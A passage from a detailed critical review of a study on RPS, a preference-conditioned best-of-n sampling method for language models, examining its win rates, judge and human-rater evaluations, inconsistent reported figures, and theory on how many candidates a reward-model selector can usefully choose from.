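Mao and colleagues repeated the judging with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stronger model that Anthropic released in 2025, using the same instructions. They also paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to compare answers to HelpSteer2 prompts at 20° and 45°. At 45° the three kinds of judge gave these win rates:

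| Model and dataset | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPA, UltraFeedback | 69.1 | 57.6 | – |
| DPA, HelpSteer | 64.3 | 52.2 | – |
| DPA, HelpSteer2 | 68.8 | 60.9 | 72.1 |
| DPO, UltraFeedback | 51.7 | 52.5 | – |
| DPO, HelpSteer | 54.5 | 52.4 | – |
| DPO, HelpSteer2 | 54.5 | 51.5 | 50.4 |
| SFT, UltraFeedback | 52.4 | 50.6 | – |
| SFT, HelpSteer | 59.8 | 54.0 | – |
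| SFT, HelpSteer2 | 94.3 | 83.5 | 85.5 |

RPS had a lower win rate with Claude as the judge than with GPT-4o-mini in eight of these nine cases. Its average over all 72 combinations was 53.6% with Claude, compared with 57.4% with GPT-4o-mini. The headline result fell from 69.1% to 57.6%. That is still above 50% by much more than the sampling error, but a user would notice the improvement far less often.

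Claude's verdicts also weaken the claim that RPS helps more as preferences become rarer. On HelpSteer, with GPT-4o-mini as judge, the DPA model's win rate rose steadily to 64.3% at 45°. With Claude as judge, it was between 58% and 59% from 15° to 35°, then fell to 51.5% at 40° and 52.2% at 45°, the two angles farthest from the training range. On UltraFeedback, the same model's win rate with Claude as judge dropped to 50.3% at 25°, then rose to its highest value at 45°. For DPA on HelpSteer2, the advantage was greatest at the largest angles with both judges.

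GPT-4o-mini's figures are therefore best treated as approximate. If both judges saw the same pairs of answers, the 11-point gap between them on HelpSteer at 40° comes from how they weigh helpfulness and length, not from an unlucky choice of prompts. The published results do not show which judge's weighting is closer to what a user at 40° would want.

The human ratings support the two largest effects on HelpSteer2. At 45°, raters preferred RPS for the DPA model even more often than GPT-4o-mini or Claude did, and their figure for the SFT model, 85.5%, was close to Claude's. They found no clear advantage for RPS with the DPO model. At 20°, raters favored RPS slightly or not at all (50.6% for DPA, 52.9% for DPO and 55.6% for SFT). The corresponding figures were 57.8%, 53.6% and 58.9% from GPT-4o-mini, and 53.0%, 51.6% and 53.4% from Claude.

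Three workers judged each pair and the majority decided. All had approval rates of at least 95% on earlier tasks. They earned one cent per comparison, and the sample pair in their instructions is about 280 words long. A worker who took a minute to read and decide would earn 60 cents an hour, which encourages guessing. Random guesses pull a win rate towards 50%, so they could have hidden a small gain for DPO but could not have produced the 85.5% for SFT. A shortcut that many workers shared, such as choosing the longer answer, could have raised that figure.

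The workers also judged by a different definition of verbosity. Their instructions defined it as appropriate length, neither too short to help nor needlessly long. GPT-4o-mini and Claude were given only the word "verbosity" and its weight, which at 45° reads naturally as a request for more text. The large gains at 45° on HelpSteer2 persisted under the workers' definition, so the RPS answers there probably differed from the baseline's in more than length. Mao and colleagues do not report how many prompts the workers saw. If they saw all 518, the margin is again 4.3 points, and only the SFT result at 20° is distinguishable from no effect.

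Mao and colleagues print one comparison per model from these tests, each a win for RPS at 45°. The DPO example is the request for synonyms of "beautiful" that also appears in Wang's documentation. The baseline gave ten synonyms and a short explanation, while RPS gave a numbered list of 50. A user who weights verbosity as heavily as helpfulness may well prefer the longer list. In the DPA example, a report on homelessness, the baseline listed general causes, while RPS cited a specific count of homeless people and recent trends.

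The SFT example is less convincing. A user asked for an explanation of "master slave replication nsql", where "nsql" is probably a misspelling of NoSQL, a family of databases. Both answers explained NSQ, a messaging system. GPT-4o-mini chose the RPS answer, and Mao and colleagues praise its technical accuracy. But if the user meant NoSQL, neither answer addressed the question.

### Other numbers of neighbours and other angles

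The main tests used five neighbours within 30° of the target. On HelpSteer2, Mao and colleagues also tried fewer neighbours and other angle limits, with GPT-4o-mini as judge. These are the average win rates over eight target preferences:

| Neighbours | Largest angle | DPA | DPO | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30° | 60.8 | 53.5 | 67.3 |
| 4 | 30° | 56.4 | 49.6 | 56.2 |
| 3 | 30° | 54.3 | 49.4 | 56.4 |
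| 5 | 20° | 54.8 | 48.5 | 55.7 |
| 5 | 40° | 57.9 | 50.1 | 55.9 |

With the DPO model, RPS scored slightly below 50% in three of the five settings and was level in a fourth. It showed a gain only in the setting used for the main tests. The shortfalls are within the sampling error, so they don't show that RPS harms this model, but they make the model's small gains elsewhere look fragile. The DPA and SFT models gained in every setting, so their benefit does not depend on finding the right one.

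The main setting was the best for all three models, often by a wide margin. The SFT model gained 11 points when the number of neighbours rose from four to five, after gaining nothing between three and four. It lost about as much when the angle limit changed from 30° to 20° or 40°. Mao and colleagues chose 30° to balance variety against closeness to the user's wishes. That trade-off could produce a peak, but it does not explain the sudden jump at the fifth neighbour.

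Part of the peak may also come from the pilot runs behind that choice. The paper does not specify whether those runs included the HelpSteer2 validation prompts. If they did, the choice favoured whatever happened to work on those prompts, and the gain would be smaller on new ones.

The comparisons with fewer neighbours are also uncertain because the paper does not specify whether the baseline drew fewer answers too. If it still drew five, RPS was at a disadvantage. With identical answer distributions and a perfect judge, the best of three answers beats the best of five only 37.5% of the time, and the best of four beats it 44.4% of the time. A noisier judge would bring both rates closer to 50%. This disadvantage could therefore explain the DPO results with three and four neighbours, but it could not explain the 48.5% at 20°, where RPS had all five neighbours.

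### Figures that do not fit together

The published averages mostly disagree with the detailed results. Taking the mean of the eight angles reproduces the published figure for only two of the nine combinations, DPO and SFT on UltraFeedback. The other seven published averages are too low by between 0.4 and 2.6 points:

| Model and dataset | Published average | Mean of the eight angles |
|---|---|---|
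| DPA, UltraFeedback | 58.7 | 59.7 |
| DPA, HelpSteer | 58.8 | 59.9 |
| DPA, HelpSteer2 | 59.7 | 60.8 |
| DPO, HelpSteer | 52.4 | 53.2 |
| DPO, HelpSteer2 | 53.4 | 53.8 |
| SFT, HelpSteer | 56.0 | 57.0 |
| SFT, HelpSteer2 | 65.4 | 68.0 |

The main text gives a third value for SFT on HelpSteer2, 67.3%, which matches the average from the tests of other settings. Mao and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini only once for each combination and angle, so there should be a single average. The figures may come from different rounds of the experiment. None of the discrepancies turns a gain into a loss, but a difference of one or two points matters for the DPO model because its whole advantage is not much bigger.

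Claude's results have similar problems. The published average for DPO on HelpSteer2 is 56.2%, but the results for the eight angles average 53.7%. Mao and colleagues ran Claude three times and describe the published standard deviations as variation between runs. On UltraFeedback, however, the published values for the three models (2.2, 0.7 and 1.1 points) exactly match the standard deviations across the eight angles. Mao and colleagues probably mislabelled these values, which would leave the variation between runs unknown.

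With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the results on the two HelpSteer datasets are also surprisingly regular. The win rate rises at every step from 10° to 45° for all three models on both datasets. The DPO results on HelpSteer run from 51.7% to 54.5% and stay within 0.13 points of a straight line, although a single win among 503 comparisons changes the rate by 0.2 points. Eight independent samples of that size would typically scatter around the line by about 2.2 points. Reusing the same prompts reduces the scatter, but both methods had to generate new answers at each angle. With Claude as judge, the same series moves irregularly between 49.8% and 55.4%. Until someone checks the individual verdicts, which would show where the regularity comes from, the smooth rise is weaker evidence of a trend than it appears.

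An independent replication would resolve more uncertainty than any recalculation. As of early December 2026, searches for the paper's title and the method's name find no replication and no later work that builds on RPS, though they could easily miss a follow-up that mentions it only in a reference list.

### Computing cost

Replicating the 94.3% result, with ten answers to each of 518 prompts, would take about 24 hours on one data-centre graphics processor comparable to an Nvidia A100. Mao and colleagues timed the SFT model on such a processor, using HelpSteer2 prompts at 25° and 40°, and found that one answer took 16.8 seconds on average.

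Both RPS and best-of-5 require far more computation than an ordinary reply. Generating five answers one after another takes 84 seconds, compared with 17 for a single answer. Generating them in parallel shortens the wait but still requires the extra computation.

Peak memory was 14.73 GB for both methods, roughly what a model of this size needs for its weights alone. The reward model has 7.11 billion weights, according to Wang's documentation, and would need another 14 GB at the usual two bytes per weight. The measurement must therefore exclude the reward model, or the program loaded the two models in turn. A service that keeps both in memory needs about twice as much memory as the published figure.

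### Comparing the three training methods

Mao and colleagues conclude that RPS helps SFT models most, because their training does not teach them to follow preference weights, and DPO models least, because they may already be robust to unusual preferences. The support for the first claim comes from HelpSteer2. On HelpSteer, the DPA model gained more than the SFT model, averaging 59.9% against 57.0%, and on UltraFeedback the SFT model gained no more than the DPO model. The explanation for SFT models is also incomplete, because Zephyr, the DPO model, never learned to follow preference weights either.

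A small gain isn't evidence of robustness, because the win rate would also be close to 50% if the weights in the prompt had little effect on Zephyr's answers, however badly those answers suited the user.

The comparison with SFT has another weakness, because the model used for SFT has a different training history from the DPO and DPA models. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, trained Mistral 7B by SFT on about 200,000 conversations written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. They then ran three passes of DPO over UltraFeedback with $\beta = 0.1$, pairing the highest-rated of four answers with a random one of the other three. Wang and colleagues built their DPA model from the same SFT checkpoint and the same UltraFeedback prompts.

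Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 does not share that checkpoint or, as far as anyone outside the company knows, that data. According to Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2*, it comes from a newer base model, Mistral-7B-v0.2, which can process longer texts. The card does not identify the training data. It also describes a prompt format with no separate place for a system prompt, and Mao and colleagues do not explain where they put the weights for this model.

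Even the label "SFT" is doubtful. In *La Plateforme* (2023), which announced the model, Mistral AI lists both fine-tuning and DPO among the techniques behind its instruction-following models. It doesn't say which techniques it used on which model, so this one may also have had DPO. The model is also no weaker or less finished than Zephyr. On MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 rates conversations from 1 to 10, Mistral AI reports 7.6 for it, and Tunstall and colleagues report 7.34 for Zephyr.

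Running RPS on the SFT checkpoint that both Zephyr and the DPA model started from would have been a cleaner comparison, because the three models would have differed only in their training after SFT. That checkpoint is public, and Wang and colleagues had already used it as their SFT model. The large gains on HelpSteer2 were measured on one particular Mistral model, so they are weak evidence about SFT in general.

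Sources also conflict on the DPA model's origin. Wang's documentation for the released model lists Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 as its starting point, which would make it related to the SFT model instead. The documentation is probably wrong, because the project's code page, RLHFlow's *Directional Preference Alignment* (2024), names and links to Zephyr's SFT checkpoint, in agreement with the published paper.

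If so, the comparison between DPA and DPO is the most informative in the study. Trained from the same checkpoint and prompts, the DPA model averaged about 60% on each dataset and the DPO model between 52% and 54%. In Claude's evaluation the difference was smaller, with DPA ahead by 2.2 points on UltraFeedback, 4.7 on HelpSteer and 0.7 on HelpSteer2. Only the DPA model was trained to follow weights, but it was also the only one trained on answers picked by the reward model that RPS uses. The reward model alone is unlikely to explain the difference in gains, because the baseline uses it too. More likely, changing the weights changes the DPA model's answers more than the DPO model's, which gives RPS a wider choice.

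## Do the gains come from better-trained neighbours?

Mao and colleagues attribute the gains to neighbouring preferences that the model is better trained on. But a wider choice of answers could produce similar gains even if the model handled every preference equally well. The set-up of the tests gives some evidence about which explanation is right.

### Where the neighbours lie

A target of 45° has neighbours between 15° and 75°. DPA's training covered only -45° to 0°, so the model was trained on none of them. Only targets up to 30° can have a neighbour in the trained range, and at 30° the only such neighbour is 0°. The table shows how often RPS would reach the trained range if it drew five directions evenly within 30° of the target. The last two columns give the DPA model's win rates, averaged over the three datasets.

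| Target | Neighbours | Share in trained range | Chance that at least one of five is | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | -20° to 40° | 33% | 87% | 55.4 | 53.0 |
| 15° | -15° to 45° | 25% | 76% | 56.6 | 54.5 |
| 20° | -10° to 50° | 17% | 60% | 56.4 | 55.2 |
| 25° | -5° to 55° | 8% | 35% | 58.9 | 53.1 |
| 30° | 0° to 60° | 0% | 0% | 60.3 | 53.8 |
| 35° | 5° to 65° | 0% | 0% | 61.9 | 55.8 |
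| 40° | 10° to 70° | 0% | 0% | 64.3 | 55.4 |
| 45° | 15° to 75° | 0% | 0% | 67.4 | 56.9 |

With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the win rate keeps rising even at angles where no neighbours are trained. With Claude as judge, the rise is much weaker, but the average is still highest at 45°. Human raters found no gain for the DPA model at 20° (50.6%), where some neighbours are trained, and a large gain at 45° (72.1%), where none are. The largest gains from RPS therefore cannot come from preferences the model was trained on.

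A weaker form of the explanation is still possible. The model may get worse gradually outside the trained range, so that it handles 15° better than 45° although it was trained on neither. In their main text, Mao and colleagues state roughly this assumption for neighbours closer than the target to the average training preference, which is -22.5° for DPA. But RPS can draw neighbours up to 30° away on either side of the target, so if it draws evenly, about half of them are farther from that average than the target is.

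Suppose the points an answer loses to poor training grow with the square of the angle, from 4 at 20° to about 20 at 45° and 49 at 70°. For a user at 45°, answers written for neighbours at 20° and 70° then lose 26.5 points on average, compared with about 20 for an answer written for the user's own direction. RPS still gains because its selector discards the answer written for 70°. So even if the gains come from better-trained neighbours, they also depend on varied candidates and a selector that can tell them apart.

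The outer neighbours are also poor choices according to the model's documentation, in which Wang suggests a helpfulness weight of at least 71. For a target of 45°, half of the possible neighbours have weights below this, the lowest being 26 at 75°.

The tests with other angle limits also offer little support for this explanation. Raising the limit from 30° to 40° brings the trained range within reach of every target up to 40°, but it lowered the DPA model's average win rate on HelpSteer2 from 60.8% to 57.9%. The wider limit also allows directions as far out as 85°, which may have cancelled any benefit.

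### Models that never trained on directions

The DPO and SFT models are not known to have been trained on preference vectors, so it is unclear what "better-trained neighbour" means for them. Yet the SFT model has the highest win rate in the study.

Mao and colleagues write that this model treats the weights as ordinary instructions and does not have the sharp drop they attribute to DPA. That fits its flat results on UltraFeedback but not its results on HelpSteer2, where its win rate rises far more steeply than DPA's. If a rising win rate is a sign of failing answers at the target, this model, which has no trained directions, fails most.

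One published example suggests that such models may misread the weights. The DPO model's list of 50 synonyms for "beautiful" ends with a note that the "weightage" of each synonym may vary. The user's question isn't about weights, so the word probably comes from the system prompt. If so, the model treated the weights partly as a topic to write about.

### The missing measurement

The explanation depends on the baseline's answers getting worse at larger angles. Mao and colleagues infer this from the DPA model's rising win rates, but those win rates alone are not enough to establish it.

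They could measure the decline without generating new text, because the baseline already includes five answers to each prompt at each of eight angles. For a user at 45°, they would score all these answers with that user's weights and average the scores for each angle. If the answers written for 15° or 20° score higher on average than those written for 45°, a neighbour's prompt serves this user better. If the average is highest at 45°, neighbours nearer the training range are worse on average, and the gains must come from something else.

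The shortened system prompt complicates any such measurement for DPA, because its wording was unfamiliar to the model at every angle, even where the weights were familiar. Both methods used this prompt, so it gives RPS no direct advantage, but it may have weakened the model's response to the weights. Comparing this prompt with Wang's documented one at -20°, well inside the trained range, would show how much the wording matters.

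### Which output counts as verbosity?

A possible scoring error could change what the gains mean. Mao and colleagues describe one output as verbosity, but Wang's list gives it as an overall quality score. Checking whether the program makes the same mistake would require the code that produced the results.

If the selector uses the sixth output, overall quality, in place of verbosity, it ignores length. At 45° it adds helpfulness to overall quality, and changing the target only changes the weights on these two ratings. Wang's bare list of synonyms is rated 69.0 for helpfulness, 35.9 for verbosity and 63.8 for overall quality. A hypothetical longer answer might be rated 66, 55 and 58. For a user at 45°, the longer answer scores higher with the correct output, by 85.6 to 74.1. With the sixth output the list scores higher, by 93.9 to 87.7, although this user wants length.

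Both methods use the same selector, so the error alone would not favour RPS. But the gains would then show that RPS finds generally better answers, rather than answers that suit an unusual preference. Correcting the error could raise or lower the win rates. If Mao and colleagues kept the candidates, they could rescore them and have the judge reassess only the pairs in which a selected answer changed.

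The human raters' approval of RPS at 45° does not show whether the selector was picking for quality by mistake, because both of their criteria concerned quality. One criterion was whether an answer's length was appropriate. NVIDIA, which released HelpSteer, defines verbosity differently, as the amount of detail relative to what the prompt asks for. An answer with twice the requested detail therefore rates high on verbosity but should have lost points with the raters.

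### A wider choice of answers

RPS could also win because five different prompts produce more varied answers than one prompt used five times. The best of five draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. Let $\mu$ be the average target score and $\sigma$ the standard deviation among answers to the same prompt with the same weights. Suppose that the neighbours are no better than the target on average, but that their individual averages differ, with a standard deviation of $\tau$. If the scores are roughly normal, the expected best scores are

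$$\text{baseline: } \mu + 1.16\,\sigma, \qquad \text{RPS: } \mu + 1.16\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}.$$

With $\sigma = 6$ and $\tau = 4.5$, the scores under RPS have a standard deviation of 7.5. The best answer is expected to score 8.7 points above the mean, compared with 7.0 for the baseline. A judge who always agreed with the scorer would prefer the RPS answer about 60% of the time, which is close to the DPA model's average win rate with GPT-4o-mini. For a win rate of 69%, the standard deviation of RPS scores would have to be about 1.5 times the baseline's.

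If the model follows its prompts well, answers written for other preferences should suit the user less. In this example, the benefit of variety disappears once the neighbours' average falls 1.7 points below the target's. A moderate angle limit could therefore work best even if training played no part, since a small limit adds little variety and a large one adds answers that suit the user too poorly.

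A wider choice can also explain why the gains grow with the angle. Verbosity has a weight of only 0.17 at 10° but 0.71 at 45°, so if different prompts mainly change the length of the answers, they hardly affect the target score at 10° but affect it strongly at 45°. Suppose that the model is equally good at every angle, that helpfulness and verbosity vary independently among answers to the same prompt, each with a standard deviation of 6 points, and that the neighbours' average verbosity also has a standard deviation of 6. RPS then raises the standard deviation of the target score from 6 to only 6.1 at 10°, for a win rate of about 51%, but to 7.3 at 45°, for a win rate of about 60%.

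This explanation also has weaknesses. Nobody has published the spread of the scores, so the numbers above are only illustrations. If the program uses the overall quality score as the verbosity score, differences in length do not directly affect the target score, and something else must cause the growth with the angle.

Variety alone is also an implausible explanation for the SFT model's 94.3%, because RPS scores would have to vary nearly eight times as much as the baseline's. The result would fit better if the baseline failed outright at weights of 71 and 71, for instance if the model often wrote about the weights instead of answering. Reading a few dozen of the baseline's answers would show whether this happened.

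### Judges and length

The judges may have contributed to the pattern if they reward length too much. At 45° a judge should give some credit for length, because the user asked for it. The judge is biased only if it gives more credit than the weights justify, or gives the same credit when the weights change.

Recent evidence does not suggest that GPT-4o-mini has a strong general verbosity bias. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured this bias in 21 judges on MT-Bench. GPT-4o-mini had the highest value, but only 0.010, and 17 of the judges were below 0.005. The measurement used a single set of instructions and one definition of a length difference, so the result may not hold for a prompt that explicitly gives verbosity a weight.

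Other tests find larger effects that differ between models. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three judges favoured answers expanded with filler, with bias scores from +0.24 to +0.44. GPT-4o was nearly neutral at -0.04, and Claude slightly favoured the shorter answer at -0.12. All of them usually preferred a complete answer to one cut short. If RPS answers tend to be longer, a bias towards shorter answers could help explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave RPS lower win rates than GPT-4o-mini did. The published results do not include the answer lengths needed to check this.

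GPT-4o looks less neutral in *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of long answers to questions. In 248 of the 419 cases (59%) where it disagreed with people, it chose a long answer over a concise one they preferred. This is only mild evidence of bias, because the share also depends on how often people preferred the concise answer.

More seriously, a judge may not be able to apply numerical weights at all. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 21 judges compare about 50,000 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 attributes. After the researchers excluded two judges strongly affected by answer order, pairs of judges that chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. They differed in how much weight they gave each attribute. GPT-4o-mini and Claude may also have weighted attributes differently in the RPS tests.

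Naming the criteria in the prompt did not give direct control over this weighting. Cao and colleagues estimated each judge's weights from its choices and compared them with weights fitted to reference labels. When they gave Qwen3.5-4B a list of six criteria, its choices matched the labels more often, but its estimated weights moved further from those fitted to the labels. Their lists had no numerical weights, so the result is only indirect evidence about the prompt that Mao and colleagues used, but it is a good reason to check whether "verbosity (weight = 0.71)" has the intended effect.

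One could check whether the judge follows the weights by showing it the same pairs of answers twice, once with the weights for 10° and once with those for 45°. If it does, the longer answer should win more often at 45° among pairs in which one answer is more helpful and the other is longer. If the verdicts hardly change, the judge is using its own criteria at every angle, and any rise in the win rate must come from the answers.

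A program could also do the weighting instead of the judge. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute comparisons and fitted new weights to reference labels, which raised average agreement with those labels from 66.5% to 72.0%. In the RPS tests the user's weights are already known, so a program could apply them directly. But the judge would need to rate how much the answers differ on each attribute. If it named only the better answer on each, helpfulness would decide every conflict below 45°, where it always has the larger weight.

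### Experiments that could decide

The best evidence for the training explanation does not distinguish better training from a wider choice. The gains grow with the angle, but the example with equally good prompts shows that this could happen under either explanation. Human raters confirm the gains at 45° for two of the three models, which makes it unlikely that an automated judge's bias towards longer answers produced the whole effect, but people would prefer the RPS answers in either case.

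Four changes to the experiment would give clearer evidence, because the two explanations predict different results:

| Experiment | If better training causes the gains | If a wider choice causes them |
|---|---|---|
| For a 45° target, use neighbours only from 15° to 45°, then only from 45° to 75° | The first set gains and the second loses | Both sets gain by similar amounts |
| Use a target of -22° with neighbours from -44° to 0°, all in DPA's trained range | No gain | A gain remains |
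| Raise the baseline's temperature until its target scores vary as much as those of RPS | RPS keeps its lead | The lead disappears |
| Keep the weights at 71 and 71 but word the system prompt in five different ways | Little gain | A gain that depends on how much the answers vary |

The first two experiments need the DPA model because it is the only one whose trained range is known. The second is especially useful because all the directions in it were trained equally. If RPS still did better there, the gain would have to come from the variety of the answers or the way the judge compares them, not from better-trained neighbours.

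Temperature controls how often a model chooses less likely words. Wang and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0 to generate varied candidates in training and 0.7 in their evaluation. A higher temperature can also make answers worse, so the third experiment should report the average target score along with the spread. If the average falls sharply, the baseline might lose for that reason alone.

The experiment with reworded prompts suits all three models, and it is the fairest test for DPO and SFT because it assumes nothing about trained directions. The rewordings should vary the target score about as much as the neighbours do. Otherwise, they could fail to match RPS simply because they changed the score too little.

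Length-matched judging would address the remaining doubt about the judges, for example by comparing only pairs whose lengths differ by less than 10%. If the win rate at 45° stayed near 69%, the RPS answers would have to be better in some way besides length. A fall to 50% would be harder to interpret, because extra length is part of what this user wants, so matching removes deserved credit along with any bias. Combining this test with the change of weights on identical pairs would help distinguish deserved credit from bias.

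None of this requires much computing, and the tests of the judges need no new answers at all.

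## How far can more samples and a good selector go?

RPS can only return one of the five answers it generated, whether its gains come from better-trained neighbours or from a wider choice. It therefore serves a user with an uncommon preference well only if one of the five suits them and the scorer picks it. Generating more answers makes a suitable one more likely, but also gives the scorer more chances to overrate a bad one.

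### The best possible guarantee

Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, work out how well one model could serve everybody if it wrote $k$ answers to each prompt and each user picked a favourite. The rival is any model that writes a single answer. The $k$ answers win if a randomly chosen user likes at least one of them as much as the rival's. For every $k$, Cai and Zheng prove, there is a model whose $k$ independent draws win at least

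$$\frac{k}{k+1}$$

of the time against every such rival, and no model can guarantee more in general. One answer guarantees 50%, four guarantee 80% and nine guarantee 90%. Going from four answers to nine halves the failures, but halving them again would take 19.

The proof uses a game in which $k+1$ players each write one answer and try to be the user's sole favourite. If they all use the same strategy, each succeeds at most $1/(k+1)$ of the time. Cai and Zheng show that this game has an equilibrium in which all players share a strategy and none can gain by changing it alone. A rival facing $k$ draws from that strategy takes the place of the remaining player, so it also wins at most $1/(k+1)$ of the time.

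The guarantee is an average over users, which limits its value for small groups. To meet it, the $k$ answers must sometimes include any answer that is the favourite of more than $1/(k+1)$ of users (20% for $k = 4$, 10% for $k = 9$). Groups of that size or smaller have no such protection. If 80% of users prefer answer A and 20% prefer B, a model that writes A all four times meets the 80% guarantee but never serves the other 20%. The equilibrium strategy instead writes B 41% of the time, so B appears among the four answers for 88% of prompts.

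Developers also have to choose the number of answers before training. If a program draws only four answers from a model trained for nine, the guarantee falls from 90% to 40%, while a model trained for four would guarantee 80%. Drawing more than nine answers from the model trained for nine does not raise its guarantee above 90%.

If the rival also draws several answers ($\ell$) from one model, the best guaranteed win rate falls to $k/(k+\ell)$. RPS and its baseline each drew five answers in the tests, so the guarantee is only one half, and this theory gives no reason to expect RPS to win more often than that.

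Cai and Zheng describe how a developer could train such a model by having it compete with copies of itself, but they have not tried this on a language model.

### When every draw is the majority's answer

Extra answers help only if they differ, and common training goals can remove the differences. Cai and Zheng prove that this can happen with Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model to win at least half its comparisons against any rival. If 51% of users prefer one answer and 49% prefer another, the trained model always writes the first. It wins 51% of the time against a rival that always writes the second, and showing users more of its answers doesn't raise that rate because the answers are all the same.

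The earlier example of three users shows a similar problem for DPO, which their proof does not cover. With $\beta = 0.1$, the DPO optimum made the majority's bare list 1,024 times as likely as the longer answer. Five draws from that model would include the longer answer about 0.5% of the time, and it would take about 710 draws to have a 50% chance of seeing it at least once. A model that wrote the two answers equally often would produce both within four draws 88% of the time.

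### How varied are real candidates?

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the study behind the Community Alignment dataset, measured how much people's preferences and models' answers vary. It surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as a request for help with public speaking, and chose one of four answers to each.

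For most prompts, three of the answers differed along one of two dimensions that earlier research drew from the World Values Survey. One dimension runs from traditional values, such as religion and family ties, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress individual autonomy. In all five countries, a substantial share of people leaned towards each of the four combinations of these values.

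The researchers then had 21 models answer the same prompts, and a judge based on GPT-4o placed the answers on the same two scales. In English, all 21 models' answers were, on average, almost exclusively secular-rational and self-expressive. Only 41% of people's scores fell in the region the models covered. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, and in Hindi some moved towards traditional and survival values.

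Sampling several answers did little to correct this. On average across the models, four independent samples included at least one traditional answer for 15% of prompts and at least one survival answer for 30%. Raising the temperature did not reliably help, because more random wording does not necessarily express different values.

Prompting the model to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values" worked much better. Because all four came in one reply, each answer could depart from the ones before it. The share of prompts with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with a survival answer to 53%, although the prompt named neither value. With independent sampling, the average model would have needed at least 23 answers per prompt to reach the same share for traditional values, and at least nine for survival values.

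These shares count a set as a success if one answer leans the right way, however good or bad that answer is. The researchers also used the varied answers as material for learning preferences, not as a menu for users. For each value, the judge picked the answer in each set that fitted it best. The researchers then either put ten of these choices in the model's prompt or trained the model on all of them. The table gives the win rates of Llama 3.3 70B against its original version, with the same judge:

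| Value | Ten examples in the prompt, ordinary candidates | Ten examples in the prompt, varied candidates | SFT then DPO, ordinary candidates | SFT then DPO, varied candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 50.5 | 58.5 | 49.8 | 81.6 |
| Survival | 43.3 | 53.0 | 58.1 | 85.2 |
| Secular-rational | 50.2 | 56.2 | 51.0 | 64.0 |
| Self-expression | 57.7 | 86.2 | 59.0 | 87.1 |

Without training, varied examples in the prompt had a large effect only for self-expression, a value the model already favoured. The large gains for traditional and survival values came from training. Examples are therefore a weak way to move a model towards values it seldom expresses, even though the same kind of model can write answers that express them when asked for variety. Without any training, a selector that picked from those varied answers might serve users who hold these values, but the study did not measure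 that.

### When more answers make the choice worse

A selector with small flaws can do well with a few candidates and badly with many. Suppose 90% of a model's answers are ordinary and worth 50 points to the user, 9% are good and worth 80, and the selector scores all of these correctly. The remaining 1% are worth 20, but the selector scores them 95. The table shows the average worth of the answer that best-of-$n$ returns. Its last column is for a user with an uncommon preference, for whom only 0.5% of answers are good and 98.5% are ordinary.

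| $n$ | Average score from the selector | Average true value | Average true value if good answers are rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.2 | 52.4 | 49.9 |
| 5 | 63.0 | 59.3 | 49.2 |
| 20 | 79.1 | 65.4 | 46.9 |
| 100 | 89.5 | 42.0 | 35.3 |

The selector's scores keep rising as the number of answers grows, so a developer who watched only those scores would see steady progress. But the true value peaks at 17 or 18 answers and then falls, because a large set almost always contains an overrated answer. For the user with the uncommon preference, the true value falls from the start because the overrated answers are twice as common as the good ones.

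Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare reward hacking to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be whoever most overestimated the item. They prove that under best-of-$n$, as $n$ grows, the average true value either keeps moving in one direction or reverses direction exactly once. They call a decline in true value inevitable, but their theorem also allows steady improvement. Which case occurs depends on where the scorer's errors lie.

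They also tested a softer rule that picks each candidate with a probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$, where $r$ is its score and $\lambda$ sets how much the score counts. In one test, they made the scorer wrong only about the 5% of answers it rated highest. With a well-chosen $\lambda$, the softer rule then gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-$n$, starting at around 50 candidates. RPS draws only five, so this kind of error should do it little harm. Scores that don't reflect what the user wants do harm at any $n$. The possible confusion of verbosity with overall quality in the RPS tests would be an error of that kind.

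### The coverage coefficient

The penalty for rare answers has a general form. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, define the coverage coefficient of a prompt as

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right],$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model that writes the candidates and $\pi^*$ is an ideal model for the user. If the ideal model writes only good answers, in the same proportions as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ does, $C$ is one divided by the probability that a draw is good. An answer that appears in 4% of draws gives $C = 25$, and the longer answer in the three-user example gives $C = 1{,}025$. The coefficient measures missing answers, not the missing weights of the coverage gap.

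Let $\varepsilon$ be the scorer's typical error, measured as a root mean square over the candidate model's own answers. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method of selection can come closer to the ideal model than

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\,\varepsilon\sqrt{C},$$

however many answers it draws. With a typical error of 5 points on a 100-point scale, this is 6 points for $C = 25$ and 40 points for $C = 1{,}025$. The reason is that rare answers hardly affect an average error, so a scorer can be accurate on average and still be far wrong about exactly the answers that an unusual user needs.

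For best-of-$n$, they also bound the shortfall from the ideal model. Leaving out constants, and with rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is

$$\frac{C\log(1/\varepsilon)}{n} + \varepsilon\sqrt{n}.$$

As $n$ grows, the first term shrinks because the set is more likely to contain a good answer. The second term grows because the set also contains more of the rare answers that the scorer scores inaccurately. A larger $C$ requires more draws, which require a better scorer.

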